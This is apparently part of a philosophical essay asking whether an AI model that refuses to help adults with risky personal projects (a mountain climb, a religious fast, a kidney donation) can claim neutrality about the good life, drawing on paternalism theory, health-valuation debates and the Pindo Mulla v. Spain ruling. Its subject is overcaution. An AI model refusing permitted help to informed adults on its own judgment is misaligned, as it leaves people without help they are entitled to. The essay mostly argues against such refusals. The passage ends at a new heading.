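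As a middle way, a company might reject only weights that nobody else can understand. Dworkin hints at this when he says that the seat-belt man's horror of inconvenience does not seem "comprehensible or reasonable". *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's more extreme example of someone who wants to turn on every radio they come across, an aim in which most people can see no good. But most people can see some point in keeping a religious duty, saving a stranger or climbing a mountain, even if they would never do it themselves, and understanding these aims doesn't tell us how much risk they are worth.

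Dworkin warns that in sensitive areas of personal liberty, a dispute about what rational people would agree to may be a disagreement about values. His warning also applies to the seat-belt case, or at least to any attempt to extend that case to people who are not average.

### Blocking a choice because of how somebody weighed it

Cholbi helps explain why people might mind such a refusal. He separates three abilities involved in acting for reasons: seeing which aims are worth anything, weighing them against one another, and carrying out the choice. His example is a recovered alcoholic who does not want her adult son to drink. She could try to keep him ignorant of alcohol's appeal, or exaggerate its dangers so that he weighs it differently. If he has already decided not to drink, she could hide a heavy-drinking friend's invitation from him. Cholbi thinks hiding the invitation is the least objectionable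 because it interferes only with how the son carries out his own aim, which reflects less of who he is than how he weighs his aims.

Like hiding the invitation, a protective refusal withholds a means but does not interfere with the user's thinking. In that respect it is better than a false warning about the danger. But the mother is helping her son do what he has decided to do, whereas an assistant that refuses to help the climber does so because it rejects his decision.

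Arneson himself is willing to override the weights people assign. He argues that the principled arguments against hard paternalism fail, because a small interference can sometimes save a person from an enormous harm. He links hard paternalism to the view that people ultimately want really worthwhile lives, which may differ from what they want now, and he counts autonomy as a key part of such a life. Accepting this defence, like accepting the perfectionist one, means giving up the claim to neutrality.

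### Dworkin's exemption for mountain-climbing

Dworkin would let the state intervene in some cases where people fail to appreciate a severe danger, but he does not want this to rule out mountain-climbing, bull-fighting or racing sports cars. He says people are entitled to take some risks with their lives, including very great ones.

To explain the difference, he asks how much a restriction takes away and what the activity means to the person. A seat-belt law doesn't affect the driver's use or enjoyment of the car, and he assumes it greatly reduces a high risk of serious injury. A law against climbing would completely stop people from doing something that may be central to their idea of who they are.

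This exemption counts against treating the usefulness of health as a reason to restrict choice. Health is as useful to a climber as to a driver, and climbing kills even very good climbers. Dworkin judges the two cases differently because of what climbing can mean in a person's life, and that meaning is part of the person's conception of the good.

Dworkin's reasoning favours milder restrictions, which helps the case for an assistant's refusal. A refusal is much milder than a ban, since the climber can still find a coach or write the training plan alone. But Dworkin accepts the seat-belt law partly because it works, and a refusal may not protect the climber, who might go anyway, less well prepared.

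Dworkin ends with two limits on paternalistic laws, mainly because he does not trust lawmakers to use such laws well. The authorities must bear a heavy burden of proof about what the harm is and how likely it is, and citizens do not have to show that their conduct is safe. The authorities must also use the least restrictive alternative. If they can achieve their aim without restricting liberty, they must do so, even at great expense.

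If this burden of proof applied to an assistant, its developer would need evidence about the particular risk, not just a sense that the activity sounds reckless. In *Gratuitous risk*, Ebert, Durbach and Field (2024) found that laypeople tend to rate adventure sports as more dangerous than ordinary ones. That may be accurate for some sports, but mountain disasters make the news and are easy to remember, so people who do not climb can overestimate the risk.

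The least restrictive alternative would usually be to help the user carefully. An assistant could tell the man with diabetes to agree with his doctor in advance on the blood-sugar readings at which he should break his fast. It could suggest that the climber rehearse every move on a rope first. Under Dworkin's limits, an assistant could refuse only if no help of this kind would give the user enough of the protection that a refusal would.

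### Three claims behind the word "all-purpose"

When people call health an all-purpose good, they may mean any of three things:

- **Usefulness:** health has some use in every plan of life.
- **More is better:** a plan always goes better with more health, or a better chance of survival.
- **Priority:** health outranks the goods that compete with it.

The usefulness claim is nearly true. Arneson reports a careful version from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who used the term "welfare interests" for the things a person needs to pursue just about any plan of life, including continued life, health, a clear mind, food and shelter. The words "just about" allow for odd cases, such as people who would be better off ill because a dictator sends everyone found to be healthy to work in his salt mines.

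Feinberg also held that, strictly speaking, people have a welfare interest only in a minimum amount of each of these goods. So a good can be useful without more of it being better. A novelist needs to see well enough to read, but a fighter pilot's eyesight would not improve her books. Even if most people would take more health when it required no sacrifice, they usually have to give something up to get it.

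The fasting man, the kidney donor and the climber can accept both of these claims and still go ahead. Similarly, fuel is useful on every car journey, and a fuller tank is better if the fuel is free, but the best journey is not necessarily the one that uses the least fuel.

To show that any of them should stay at home, a company needs something close to the priority claim. It has to say that health outranks this project at this level of risk, even for somebody who has considered the matter and disagrees, though it need not say that health always outranks everything. Feinberg holds that welfare interests matter mainly because they help people get what they want for its own sake. Arneson does not share that view, but allows that if it were right, we should perhaps always protect a person's choice to sacrifice those interests for a heartfelt aim.

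### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much the three claims differ. Let L be what the rest of a person's life is worth to them if they stay at home, G what the project would add, and p the probability that the project kills them.

Suppose first that only a survivor can enjoy G, as when a climber looks forward to having done the route. The climber survives with probability 1 − p and then has both L and G, so going is worth (1 − p)(L + G) on average. This is more than L when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is the same as saying that

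G/L > p/(1 − p).

Now suppose that the person achieves G even if they die. A believer may think that keeping a religious duty counts fully whether or not he survives it. Going is then worth (1 − p)L + G, which is better than staying at home when

G > pL.

Let L be 100 and G be 5. Both people do better by going if the risk is 1 per cent:

| Who gets G | Stay at home | Go at 1% risk | Go at 0.5% risk | Highest risk worth taking |
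|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a survivor | 100 | 103.95 | 104.475 | about 4.8% |
| The person, even in death | 100 | 104 | 104.5 | 5% |

Halving the risk helps both climbers, so safety is useful to each of them, but each should still go. An assistant that concludes the survivor-only climber should stay at home at a 1 per cent risk must value the rest of the climber's life at more than 495, when the climber values it at 100, or the project at less than about 1.01, when the climber values it at 5. Neither figure follows from the claim that life is useful for every plan.

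If the risk were 10 per cent, going would be worth only 94.5 to this climber. An assistant could then point out that staying at home is better by the climber's own values, without taking a view on the worth of climbing.

Now suppose the project has a safe version, with a risk close enough to zero to ignore. If it offers everything the original did, it is worth 105, and an assistant that recommends it has improved on the climber's plan. But if the risk is part of what makes the project worthwhile, the safe version adds nothing and is worth only 100. Between these extremes, the safe version is better only if it keeps more than 79 per cent of the project's worth.

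Philosophers disagree about whether risk can be part of a project's worth. Kevin Krein argues that mountaineers value things like nature, challenge and exhilaration, and that risk is only a means to them. Ebert and Robertson (2013), in *A Plea for Risk*, reply that the exhilaration of meeting danger on a mountain with skill would be a different experience without the danger. They mention Louis Lachenal, who could no longer climb seriously after frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna and tried driving dangerously instead, but found it no substitute.

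The value Ebert and Robertson describe usually depends on competence, not recklessness. A good climber reduces the risk to a level they judge acceptable and takes pride in handling what is left. If Ebert and Robertson are right, more safety is better only up to a point. Lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent might improve the climb, but removing it altogether would make it a different activity. The fasting man and the kidney donor, by contrast, do not want any danger and would gladly take a safe option that achieved the same thing.

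The example assumes that people simply average the possible outcomes, but a cautious person might give a small chance of death more weight than that. It also leaves out the harm of being overruled. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism points out, a person's good may include being respected as an independent agent, in which case paternalism takes away some of the good it is meant to protect.

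More fundamentally, some people deny that L and G can be measured on a common scale, as Taylor's account of higher goals would lead us to expect. The Christian Scientist may think that no number of extra years could make up for breaking his religion's rules, and others may think that L and G cannot be compared at all. An assistant that refuses because the risk "isn't worth it" assumes that a common scale exists and that its own numbers are right.

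### Keeping later choices open

The best reply broadens Buchanan's point about revising one's aims to say that people have to be alive to choose anything. Dworkin's argument about irreversible decisions supports this reply. He observes that some decisions, such as taking addictive drugs or doing something that destroys one's mental or physical capacities, leave a person unable to make reasoned choices afterwards. He thinks rational people would want insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Irreversibility alone is not enough reason to want it. When Dworkin took up chess, he could predict that it would occupy some of his free time and be hard to give up, but it did not threaten his whole way of life.

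Nothing is more far-reaching or irreversible than death. A company could therefore say that it takes no side between climbing and gardening, and only wants to keep the user able to choose between them. This is a serious argument, and it probably explains why many people feel differently about the climb than about the fast or the donation, which are likely to leave the person able to make other choices. MacKay's argument from fallibility, which he applies to health policy, is related but starts from people's mistakes about what is good.

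One problem is that L already includes the value of future choices. If the climber has overlooked everything they might come to care about later, and L should be 200, going at a 1 per cent risk is worth 202.95, which is still more than the 200 for staying home. Future choices are a reason to value survival more, but they would have to raise L almost fivefold to change the answer. Saying that they always come first, without making this comparison, repeats the priority claim.

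Refusing can also close off choices. A climber who could make the ascent at thirty may not be able to at sixty, and the stranger who needs a kidney may die waiting. Staying home for good may be wise, but the climber who does so loses one option for certain to avoid a small chance of losing them all.

Dworkin's discussion of suicide suggests that irreversibility mainly justifies delay. He sees no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban on suicide, but he thinks they could agree to an enforced waiting period, since fear and depression often pass. He imagines a "Suicide Board" made up of a psychologist and someone the applicant chooses. The board would have to meet and talk to the applicant, but the applicant would not need its approval. If rational people would accept no more than this for someone who intends to die, they would hardly accept a permanent refusal for someone who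 runs a 1 per cent risk and hopes to live.

Dworkin thinks people would most readily consent to paternalism that protects their ability to consider their decisions rationally and carry them out. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, takes his conclusion to be roughly that restrictions may be justified if they improve a person's ability to lead "a rationally ordered life". But not everybody wants such a life. In his essay on Feinberg, Arneson describes a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road. The man may identify with being that kind of person, and may endorse the choice even if it turns out badly. (Other drivers would have a separate complaint.)

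The appeal to later choices is weakest for somebody who can complete their plan in one act. Imagine an old woman with a failing heart who promised long ago to visit a shrine high in the mountains. She has settled her affairs and said her goodbyes, and she has nothing else she wants to do. Her doctors expect her to reach the shrine but give her a 30 per cent chance of dying on the way back. She would be happy to come home, but she cares most about arriving.

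Suppose the rest of her life is worth 4 to her and the visit is worth 5. She gets the 5 whether or not she survives the return, so going is worth 0.7 × 4 + 5, or 7.8, compared with 4 for staying. Because the visit is worth more to her than the rest of her life, going would be better even if she were certain to die on the way back. She does not want to die, but the choices that survival would keep open are of little use to her.

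She might discover a new purpose if she stayed at home, as people do, and a friend might reasonably remind her of that. But if she has already considered this, anyone who still refuses to help for her own good must think it better for her to keep her future open than to finish what she set out to do. Many people would agree, but this is a view about what makes a life go well, and she doesn't share it.

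Most climbers are not in her position. A climber of twenty-five probably has a great deal left to do and may not have thought carefully about the next fifty years. The argument from later choices gives an assistant a good reason to ask whether the climber has considered those years before it helps. If the climber has and still wants to make the ascent, repeating that they must survive to enjoy those years tells them nothing new.

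## Theory: can health policy be neutral about the good life?

Philosophers of public health were arguing about neutrality long before anybody wrote rules for AI assistants, because governments have to decide whether to discourage smoking, require helmets and pay for hip replacements. In a 1994 essay on drug prohibition, Bonnie Steinbock made an argument that closely resembles the four-step defence of protective refusals. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* reports her suggestion that a state may restrict liberty for the common good if it counts only Rawls's primary goods, such as health, as part of that good. A state that kept to this limit would avoid "imposing goals and values on individuals that they do not happen to share".

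The paper objects that liberty is a primary good too, and that Steinbock does not explain why a state should protect health at liberty's expense. It also argues that her limit permits too much. A ban on red meat would prevent many cases of colon cancer, so a majority that disapproved of eating meat could impose one and claim only to be protecting a primary good. People already give up some health to play professional sport, sit at a desk all day or work in a hospital full of infections. If a state accepts that these trade-offs can make people better off, the paper argues, it has no grounds for presuming that an informed motorcyclist who rides without a helmet has made a bad one.

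Critics call it "healthism" when a state goes too far in promoting health. Kniess (2024), in *Shaping people's preferences*, quotes the doctor Petr Skrabanek's complaint that health promotion "is no longer a personal yearning but part of state ideology". Kniess reads the critics as objecting to a state that promotes health, and objecting more to one that puts health above every other concern.

### Tobacco and the people who have not started smoking

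Kniess nevertheless defends some very strict tobacco policies. "Denormalisation" makes smoking less socially acceptable through taxes, limits on advertising, and campaigns that present it as dangerous or irresponsible. "Endgame" policies aim to end smoking almost entirely, for example by banning the sale of cigarettes to anyone born after a certain date. Both are meant to stop people from wanting to smoke, and it seems that a neutral state should not do that.

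He does not think that harm to other people justifies them. A ban on smoking in public places prevents much of that harm without trying to change what smokers want. Researchers also dispute whether smokers cost the public money, since many smokers die before drawing much of a pension.

Liberals more often say that tobacco control helps smokers get what they themselves want. Kniess calls this "means paternalism", and it is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak paternalism. One version relies on surveys in which most smokers say they wish they could quit. Kniess replies that a smoker can want to quit and also want the government to leave cigarettes alone. Some smokers may say they want to quit because it sounds respectable. And after decades of taxes and public disapproval, smokers' regret is partly a result of the government's own policies.

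A bolder version appeals to what smokers would want if they were fully informed and rational. The case for this is fairly strong, because most smokers start as children or teenagers and nicotine is addictive. But Kniess doubts that these hypothetical preferences would still be the smoker's own. People choose careers and partners with poor information and some wishful thinking, and they would not want an official to correct their choices.

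Other defenders appeal to smokers' later views, since most former smokers are glad they stopped. Kniess points out that people whom a government made to quit may feel differently from those who chose to. He also objects, much as Rawls does with his two converts, that a state could use the same argument to defend nudging everybody into its official religion.

If these appeals fail for smokers, they are unlikely to succeed for the fasting man, the kidney donor or the climber. Protecting someone from an addictive habit they took up at fourteen is much more likely to serve their "real" preferences than protecting an adult from an operation they have spent months thinking about.

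Kniess's own argument starts from the claim that governments shape preferences whatever they do. Legalising same-sex marriage, for example, seems to have reduced hostility to gay people. A government that leaves tobacco to the market is choosing to let cigarette companies shape preferences, and these companies have sold smoking to boys as daring and to girls as empowering. A government can still be neutral in its reasons for a policy, even though its effects on what people want can't be neutral.

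Kniess therefore proposes that governments step in when social conditions threaten "generic goods", such as health, that people with very different plans of life all need. He borrows the idea from Rawls's primary goods and Amartya Sen's "capabilities", people's real freedoms to do or be things, such as being well nourished or educated. In a footnote, he adds that the aim is a threshold level of health, enough to pursue a reasonable range of plans, not the highest level possible. That threshold gives no grounds for objecting to the donor's choice, since the donor expects to have enough health afterwards for almost any plan. But a fatal fall would put the climber below any threshold.

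Kniess's argument rests mostly on people who do not smoke yet, including people not yet born. They have no wish to smoke, so a policy that keeps them from forming one does not overrule them. Without such a policy, many would start young and regret it. Few people start as adults; a New Zealand study he cites found a rate of 3.1 per cent among people aged 20 to 24, and under 1 per cent after the age of 34. He compares smoking with foot-binding and with skin treatments containing arsenic, which governments discouraged partly for the sake of those who would otherwise have grown up wanting them. He expects future people who miss the option of smoking to be about as rare as people who now miss duelling.

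This argument could justify too much, because a state could also use it to keep other dangerous wishes from forming, such as the wish to climb mountains or to keep a demanding fast. Kniess has a partial answer. He thinks a policy that influences religious commitments needs a stronger justification than one that influences consumer preferences, because religious commitments usually matter more to people. He also thinks that smoking opens up few other options, and it would be much harder to say that of a religion or a serious sport.

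A developer might use the point about future people to argue that if assistants readily wrote plans for climbing without a rope, more teenagers would want to try it. That may be true, and it would be a reason for assistants to be careful when they discuss climbing with young people. But the developer would then be refusing the climber for someone else's sake, so the refusal would not be protective. The climber is more like a person who already smokes. Kniess treats existing smokers separately and thinks they have less to complain about if a ban applies only to people born after a certain date, since they can still buy cigarettes.

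He also concedes that "it is not enough to base specific policies on a neutral footing". People have interests in liberty, money and social standing as well as in health, so a government must show that it has balanced them reasonably. He would consider how much each good gains or loses, how intrusive the policy is, and how central the affected preferences are to people's lives. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, find a similar distinction in Mill. They argue that choices that shape the course of a person's life deserve strong protection, while many everyday purchases deserve no presumption in favour of liberty. The fast and the climb have a much stronger claim to that protection than a choice between cigarette brands.

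Kniess grants that some committed smokers value the freedom to smoke above health and wealth. He thinks that tobacco control policies, if they are justified, are justified mainly because future people's interests outweigh those of existing smokers. So he does not claim that the balance would favour health if a committed, well-informed adult smoker were the only person affected. An assistant that refuses to help the climber for the climber's own safety has to make that kind of claim.

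### Putting numbers on ill health

A health service has to be more precise about balance, because it has a limited budget and many treatments to choose between. Many services use "quality-adjusted life years", or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less.

Which of two treatments looks better can depend on where the values assigned to health states come from. Suppose that one treatment gives a patient ten extra years in a state of health valued at 0.6, which makes 6 QALYs. For the same money, another treatment would raise a different patient's next twenty years from 0.7 to 0.9, which makes 4. The first treatment looks better, but if officials had valued the first patient's state at 0.3, it would have produced only 3 QALYs and the second would have looked better.

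In *Calculating QALYs*, MacKay asks how officials could choose these values while respecting the public justification requirement, the principle that every member of the public must have sufficient reason to accept a policy. A person can have sufficient reason to accept a policy without agreeing to it, if her other commitments rationally require her to accept it.

Some philosophers base the requirement of neutrality on respect for the people whom a state coerces. Others, including Colin Bird, base it on the idea that citizens are joint authors of their laws. *Resisting Moralisation in Health Promotion* uses Bird's argument to extend neutrality to non-coercive health campaigns. Neither argument applies directly to an AI developer, but a developer that claims to be neutral is claiming to pass some test of this kind.

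MacKay finds that the usual ways of valuing health do not meet the requirement. One method is to ask people in poor health how they feel from moment to moment. The usual reason for relying on their answers is that a good life is a pleasant one, but plenty of people reasonably value bringing up children or finishing a doctorate despite the stress. Another method is to ask how strongly people want to avoid a condition. The usual justification is that a life goes well when people get what they want. That is also open to doubt, because someone can long to live in New York and hate it on arrival.

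Hausman (2010), in *Valuing health*, proposed another approach, which he developed in a book in 2015. He separates the private value of health, which depends on a person's own goals, from its public value, which depends on the whole range of things people might do. According to *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of methods for valuing health, he thinks a liberal state should ask "What range of worthwhile activities is available to members of the population?" (The word "worthwhile" could let a contested view of the good back in, depending on who decides which activities qualify.)

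Measuring health by what people are able to do can be far from asking what is good for them, as an example in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* shows. A young man is too ill to join the army and help resist an invasion. He may be better off for his illness, even though he is deeply committed to defending his country. Someone who measured health this way would still record the illness as a loss. This makes Hausman's approach awkward for a defender of protective refusals to adopt, because a refusal resembles the illness. A refusal may keep the climber safe, but only by making it harder to do something the climber cares about.

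Hausman measures the public value of a state of health by how much it limits people's activities and how much suffering it involves. He sorts the limits into six levels, from best to worst:

1. no limits
2. minor limits on the jobs, recreation and social life open to the person
3. major limits of the same kind
4. physical difficulty with tasks such as shopping, cooking, travelling and managing money
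5. physical difficulty with basic tasks such as eating, dressing and washing, or mental difficulty with the tasks at level 4
6. mental difficulty with basic tasks

He also distinguishes four levels of suffering: little or none, mild, moderate and severe. He counts only pain or distress that is part of the condition, not people's reactions to having it. Six levels of limitation and four of suffering make a table with 24 cells, and each cell needs a value between 0 and 1.

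MacKay thinks everyone has sufficient reason to accept both measures. For activities, he argues that people have reasons for living as they do, even if only that football is more fun than reading. They know these reasons could be mistaken, and that they might later have reason to live differently. They would then need abilities that their present plans don't use. So they have reason to value a wide range of options now, just as money is worth having before you know what you will buy with it. Even Kis's ascetic can accept that open options are worth something and still give everything away.

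Hausman justifies the measure of suffering by the state's duty of compassion, which is not obviously neutral. MacKay argues, more convincingly, that it is hard to imagine a competent person wanting the pain of an illness for its own sake. Marathon runners put up with pain, but as part of something else they value.

Even if people agree on the two measures, someone still has to fill in the table by deciding how much worse severe pain is than moderate pain, whether either is worse than being unable to cook or shop, and whether the worst cell is as bad as death or worse. Hausman suggests looking at what people with each limitation earn and how they say they feel. MacKay objects that earnings depend on what other people happen to want to pay for, and that relying on reported feelings brings back the view that a good life is a pleasant one.

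Hausman would leave the final values to a public procedure, such as a jury of citizens who reason together about what is good for the public rather than just adding up their own preferences. MacKay doubts that jurors could compare pain with disability without drawing on their own ideas of a good life.

Gansen and Klinger (2019), in *Reasoning in the valuation of health-related quality of life*, describe a trial of this kind of deliberation. In December 2017, 34 students in Bremen spent a day valuing health on six dimensions from a standard questionnaire, including pain, mental health and physical functioning. The organisers asked them to set aside personal preferences and consider how each health problem would affect a self-determined and independent life. Small groups each agreed on a scale for one dimension, and the full meeting accepted every scale except the one for pain.

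Students at the meeting could not agree on how to weight the dimensions. Some wanted to weight them equally, and others refused to weight them at all. One compared the task to choosing between plague and cholera. Another, who thought pain might matter most, admitted that she was thinking about herself or someone close to her. This disagreement is what we would expect if MacKay's argument is right, but it is weak evidence about the public at large, because the participants were a few dozen students, mostly with a background in health sciences, and they were not using Hausman's table.

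Since reasoning does not settle the numbers, MacKay turns to a fair procedure. Officials could survey citizens about each cell and average the answers, so that everybody's idea of a good life counts equally. The only constraint would be that a cell with more limitation or more suffering gets a lower value. Even this goes against some people's values. A devoted violinist might rather lose the use of her legs than the dexterity of her hands, although Hausman treats trouble getting around as worse than a minor limit on the jobs someone can do.

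MacKay accepts this because he thinks people need to agree only on a policy's general principles. Laws often run to hundreds of pages, and if everyone needed sufficient reason to accept every detail, no law would pass. This standard is sensible for legislation but gives little help to someone defending a refusal, because the climber objects only to a detail, namely how much health counts.

### Breasts, toes and pain

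Kniess and MacKay both assume that health is useful for almost any plan of life. Metz (2025), in *Intuitions about Just Public Healthcare Versus Liberal Political Theory*, argues that much of the health care people think a public hospital should provide is not useful in this way. He grants that a great deal of it is, since blindness, heart disease, lung cancer and drug addiction all make it harder to choose and pursue a wide range of aims. He also grants that a hospital concerned only with people's ability to choose would put saving lives first, at least for patients who would not be left in a vegetative state.

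But suppose a woman has a cancer that threatens one breast and cannot spread. Metz thinks a public hospital should obviously help her keep the breast, and that it should also reattach a little toe lost in an accident and remove a small tail that somebody was born with. None of these treatments does much to widen the range of things the patient can do.

One reply is that hospitals help patients pursue their particular aims. A clarinettist, for example, needs her little finger to play. Metz answers that if playing the clarinet were all that mattered, a hospital could offer her a robotic finger that worked just as well, and would have no reason to restore her own. And a hospital that served every particular aim would have to graft hair onto people who wanted to look like werewolves.

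Metz's strongest example is a patient whose Alzheimer's disease is so advanced that she is no longer aware of herself. If she is in severe pain, a hospital should relieve it, even though she will never again choose or pursue an aim.

Hausman's measure deals with this example fairly well because it counts suffering separately from limits on activity. Metz would say that a hospital that relieves her pain acts on a view about what is good, even if everyone shares that view. He distrusts appeals to shared views because they would allow the state to fund churches in a country where nearly everyone was Christian. MacKay's requirement avoids this problem because it depends on what each person has reason to accept. An atheist has strong reason to want severe pain relieved but no reason to accept a publicly funded church.

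Metz's examples of the breast and the toe are harder to answer. Losing either would leave most people at or near the top of Hausman's table, and a woman's grief at losing a breast would not count as suffering, because the grief is a reaction to her condition. Kniess's threshold does not explain these treatments either, since someone without a little toe has enough health for almost any plan. People seem to want their bodies whole for reasons that have little to do with usefulness.

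Metz then turns to hospitals that cannot save everyone and must decide whom to treat. Some principles for choosing look neutral because they mention only health, such as the principle that people who have already had a long and healthy life should give way to those who have not. Metz objects to them with a dilemma about what health is:

- If health is good for its own sake, a hospital that promotes it is acting on a view of what is good in life, and people dispute such views.
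- If health is only what is biologically normal for human beings, a hospital can promote it without judging what is good, but this is not the same as protecting people's freedom to choose how to live. A little toe is normal and makes almost no difference to that freedom.

People also disagree about what counts as healthy. McInerney (2022), in *A Biopsy of Anti-Perfectionism*, gives the example of the controversy over cochlear implants for babies born deaf.

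The dilemma does not cover every case, however. A defender can say that health is normal functioning and is valuable only for what it lets people do. Metz replies that normal functioning is not always useful, as with the toe. But it is useful when the alternative is heart disease or blindness, so he was right to grant those examples, and survival is almost always useful. A defender can value the climber's survival purely as a means, because nearly everything else the climber might want to do depends on it. That claim does not treat life as sacred or appeal to what is normal, so neither half of the dilemma applies to it.

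The donor's case is different. If the operation goes as expected, she will lose a kidney but still be able to do almost everything she did before. An assistant that refused to help her in order to keep her body intact would be protecting something like the toe. It could cite the small risk that she will die, which is an all-purpose reason, but it would then have to show that such a small risk outweighs what she hopes to do for the stranger.

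Another of Metz's examples suggests that survival does not always come first, even in a hospital. Without treatment, one patient will remain in horrific pain indefinitely and another will very probably die in his sleep. The hospital can treat only one of them. Metz says that neither patient can pursue a wide range of aims, so a hospital concerned only with that ability should choose at random, or perhaps slightly favour the patient who is about to die. Metz himself thinks the patient in agony should come first. Many people would agree, and those who disagree are not necessarily mistaken about how useful it is to be alive.

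Metz does not say whether we should give up neutrality or change our minds about what hospitals should provide. He finds some of his examples "pretty compelling", especially the Alzheimer's patient. If he is right, many health services already act on views about the good life. A company could say that its assistant only does the same, but it would then be admitting that the assistant is not neutral.

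### One budget and many lives

None of these three positions gives a figure for how much health should count when it conflicts with a religious duty, a stranger's life or a climb. Kniess asks for a reasonable balance and would consult the public in hard cases. MacKay would average people's answers. Metz argues that nobody can rank treatments properly without some view of the good, but he does not supply such a view.

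For a health service, a public vote or an average may be good enough. If three citizens value life with stiff fingers at 0.9, 0.6 and, in the violinist's case, 0.3, the average is 0.6. The service spends one budget on all three, so it needs one number, and the violinist has had as much say in it as anyone else. But if she is deciding how much risk to take with an operation on her own hands, nobody needs an average. Using 0.6 would only replace her values with those of two other people.

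MacKay distinguishes disagreement about which policy to adopt from disagreement about whether the government should regulate something at all. In the first case, everyone has reason to want some policy, so the government may choose one by a fair procedure. In the second, if the disagreement is reasonable, MacKay finds it reasonable to think that the government should not act. Disagreement over a health budget is of the first kind, because the money will run out whether or not anybody sets priorities. Disagreement over climbing without a rope looks more like the second, since many people doubt that anyone else should decide how much risk a climber may take.

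A developer also needs one set of rules for all its users, but one of those rules can be to let informed adults decide for themselves how much weight to give health against other goods. A health budget cannot leave that decision to each patient, because money spent on one patient is not available for another.

That rule may not be neutral either. Its defenders should have to explain why liberty comes before health, just as Steinbock had to explain the reverse. The rule depends on the claim that adults are entitled to the final say over the risks they take, which someone who believes that people's lives belong to God or to their families may reject. But this claim is about who should decide, and a person can accept it while thinking that climbing without a rope is a foolish way to spend a life. To justify refusing the climber, a developer would have to claim that the climb is not worth the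 risk, and people who agree about who should decide can still disagree about that.

A company might instead adopt MacKay's solution and ask the public how much risk a climb is worth. He trusts the answer because everyone affected has had an equal say in it. Users have had no such say if the company's own staff decide how much risk is worth taking.

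## Religious practice and court rulings: refusing health or life for faith

Religious believers weighed health against other things long before health services quantified the trade-off. Some refuse treatment that could save their lives, others give up food at the end of life, and many more fast while they are ill. Judges and doctors have to decide whether to stop them, and on what grounds.

### Jehovah's Witnesses and blood

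Many Jehovah's Witnesses resemble Dworkin's Christian Scientist, who refuses a transfusion to keps his body pure. Members of this Christian denomination follow a verse in the Acts of the Apostles that tells believers to "abstain from blood". They accept medicine in general, and they run committees around the world that help members get hospital treatment without transfusions. Witnesses want to be healthy for much the same reasons as other people, but they rank obedience to this command above staying alive.

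The leading European case is *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2024. Rosa Pindo Mulla learned in 2017 that she had a growth in her womb. She agreed to surgery but not to a transfusion. She signed and registered an advance directive, which is a set of written instructions for doctors to follow if a patient can no longer speak for herself. In it, she refused whole blood, red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma, even if doctors thought she needed them to survive.

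In June 2018 she began to bleed heavily. In two days her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell from 12.2 to 4.7 grams per decilitre. She again refused a transfusion, this time on a hospital form, and repeated her refusal after a doctor warned that her life could be in danger. The hospital then sent her by ambulance to La Paz, a Madrid hospital known for treating patients without transfusions.

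While Pindo Mulla was on the road, three anaesthetists at La Paz hospital faxed a judge to ask what they should do. They did not give her name, and they wrongly wrote that she had verbally rejected "all types of treatment". An hour later the judge authorised whatever treatment would save her life. She arrived fully alert, but nobody told her about the order or went through the usual consent procedure. Surgeons removed her womb and gave her three transfusions. She found out the next day, and later described the transfusions as "like a rape of my person".

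The Spanish courts upheld the order, mainly because the copy of the hospital form they had seen lacked her signature. She had signed the form, and nobody has explained why the hospital gave her an unsigned copy. All seventeen judges who heard the case at the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. They split nine to eight over whether to award her 12,000 euros in damages.

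### How the Court weighed life against self-determination

The judges reached this result without deciding whether Pindo Mulla's life was worth more than her obedience. They began with the principle that a competent adult may refuse medical treatment even if the refusal will kill her. They added that this right is not absolute, and that when a patient's life is in immediate danger the state must also consider its duty to protect life. They reconciled the two by asking how sure doctors can be of what the patient wants:

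- If a competent patient understands the consequences and her refusal is clear, specific and current, doctors should respect it.
- If doctors have reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, they should make reasonable efforts to find out.
- If they still cannot establish that she refuses, they should save her life.

This closely resembles Rawls's rule for acting on another person's behalf, which the paramedic followed with the unconscious stranger.

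Spain's lawyers argued that some patients at La Paz change their minds about refusing blood when they realise they are about to die. The worry is reasonable, and the Court agreed that patients must be free to change their decisions as well as to keep to them. That is a reason to ask the patient. Pindo Mulla said that she would not have wavered, but the doctors at La Paz never gave her the chance to confirm her refusal.

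The Court did rank some goods. In an earlier case about Witnesses in Russia, it had cited national rulings that found the public interest in protecting patients' lives very strong, but the patient's interest in autonomy stronger. This ranking concerns who should decide about treatment and implies no judgment of the ban on blood. Since the Court relied mainly on the right to private life, an atheist who refused blood for fear of infection would presumably have a similar right.

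In a narrow judgment, the Court faulted the way Spain made the decision, in particular the missing information about Pindo Mulla's written refusals and the failure to consider whether she could still decide for herself. It accepted that the doctors had saved her life and did not question their medical judgment. It also stressed that she "wished to be cured", which distinguished her from people who ask for help to die.

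This makes her case a good test of the defence of protective refusals. She found health useful and would have preferred more of it, so her case does not challenge the defence's first step. She rejected only the claim that health must take priority over competing goods.

### When the rule about blood changed

Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* announces that members may decide for themselves about blood components, though whole blood remains forbidden. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) dates this major change in teaching to 18 September 2026. Mehta (2026), in *Jehovah's Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy*, points out that hospitals rarely transfuse whole blood, so the change covers nearly every transfusion. Members may now decide for themselves whether to accept red cells, which surgeons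 gave Pindo Mulla.

A defender of protective refusals could draw strong support from this. Mehta, a critic of the Witnesses, asks how many people suffered or died under the old rule. Anyone who died for it cannot reconsider now that their church has relaxed it. Buchanan's argument that people should protect their ability to revise their beliefs looks much stronger here than it did with Kis's ascetic, because the authority these believers trusted has actually revised the belief.

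Still, nobody treating Pindo Mulla in 2018 could have known that the rule would change. A doctor who overrode patients because their religion might later change its rules could override any religious commitment. As with the climber's later choices, the possibility of change is mainly a reason to ask whether the patient has considered it. Some Witnesses will probably keep refusing red cells, now by their own decision, so doctors will have to ask each of them instead of relying on church teaching.

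### Sallekhana, the Jain vow at the end of life

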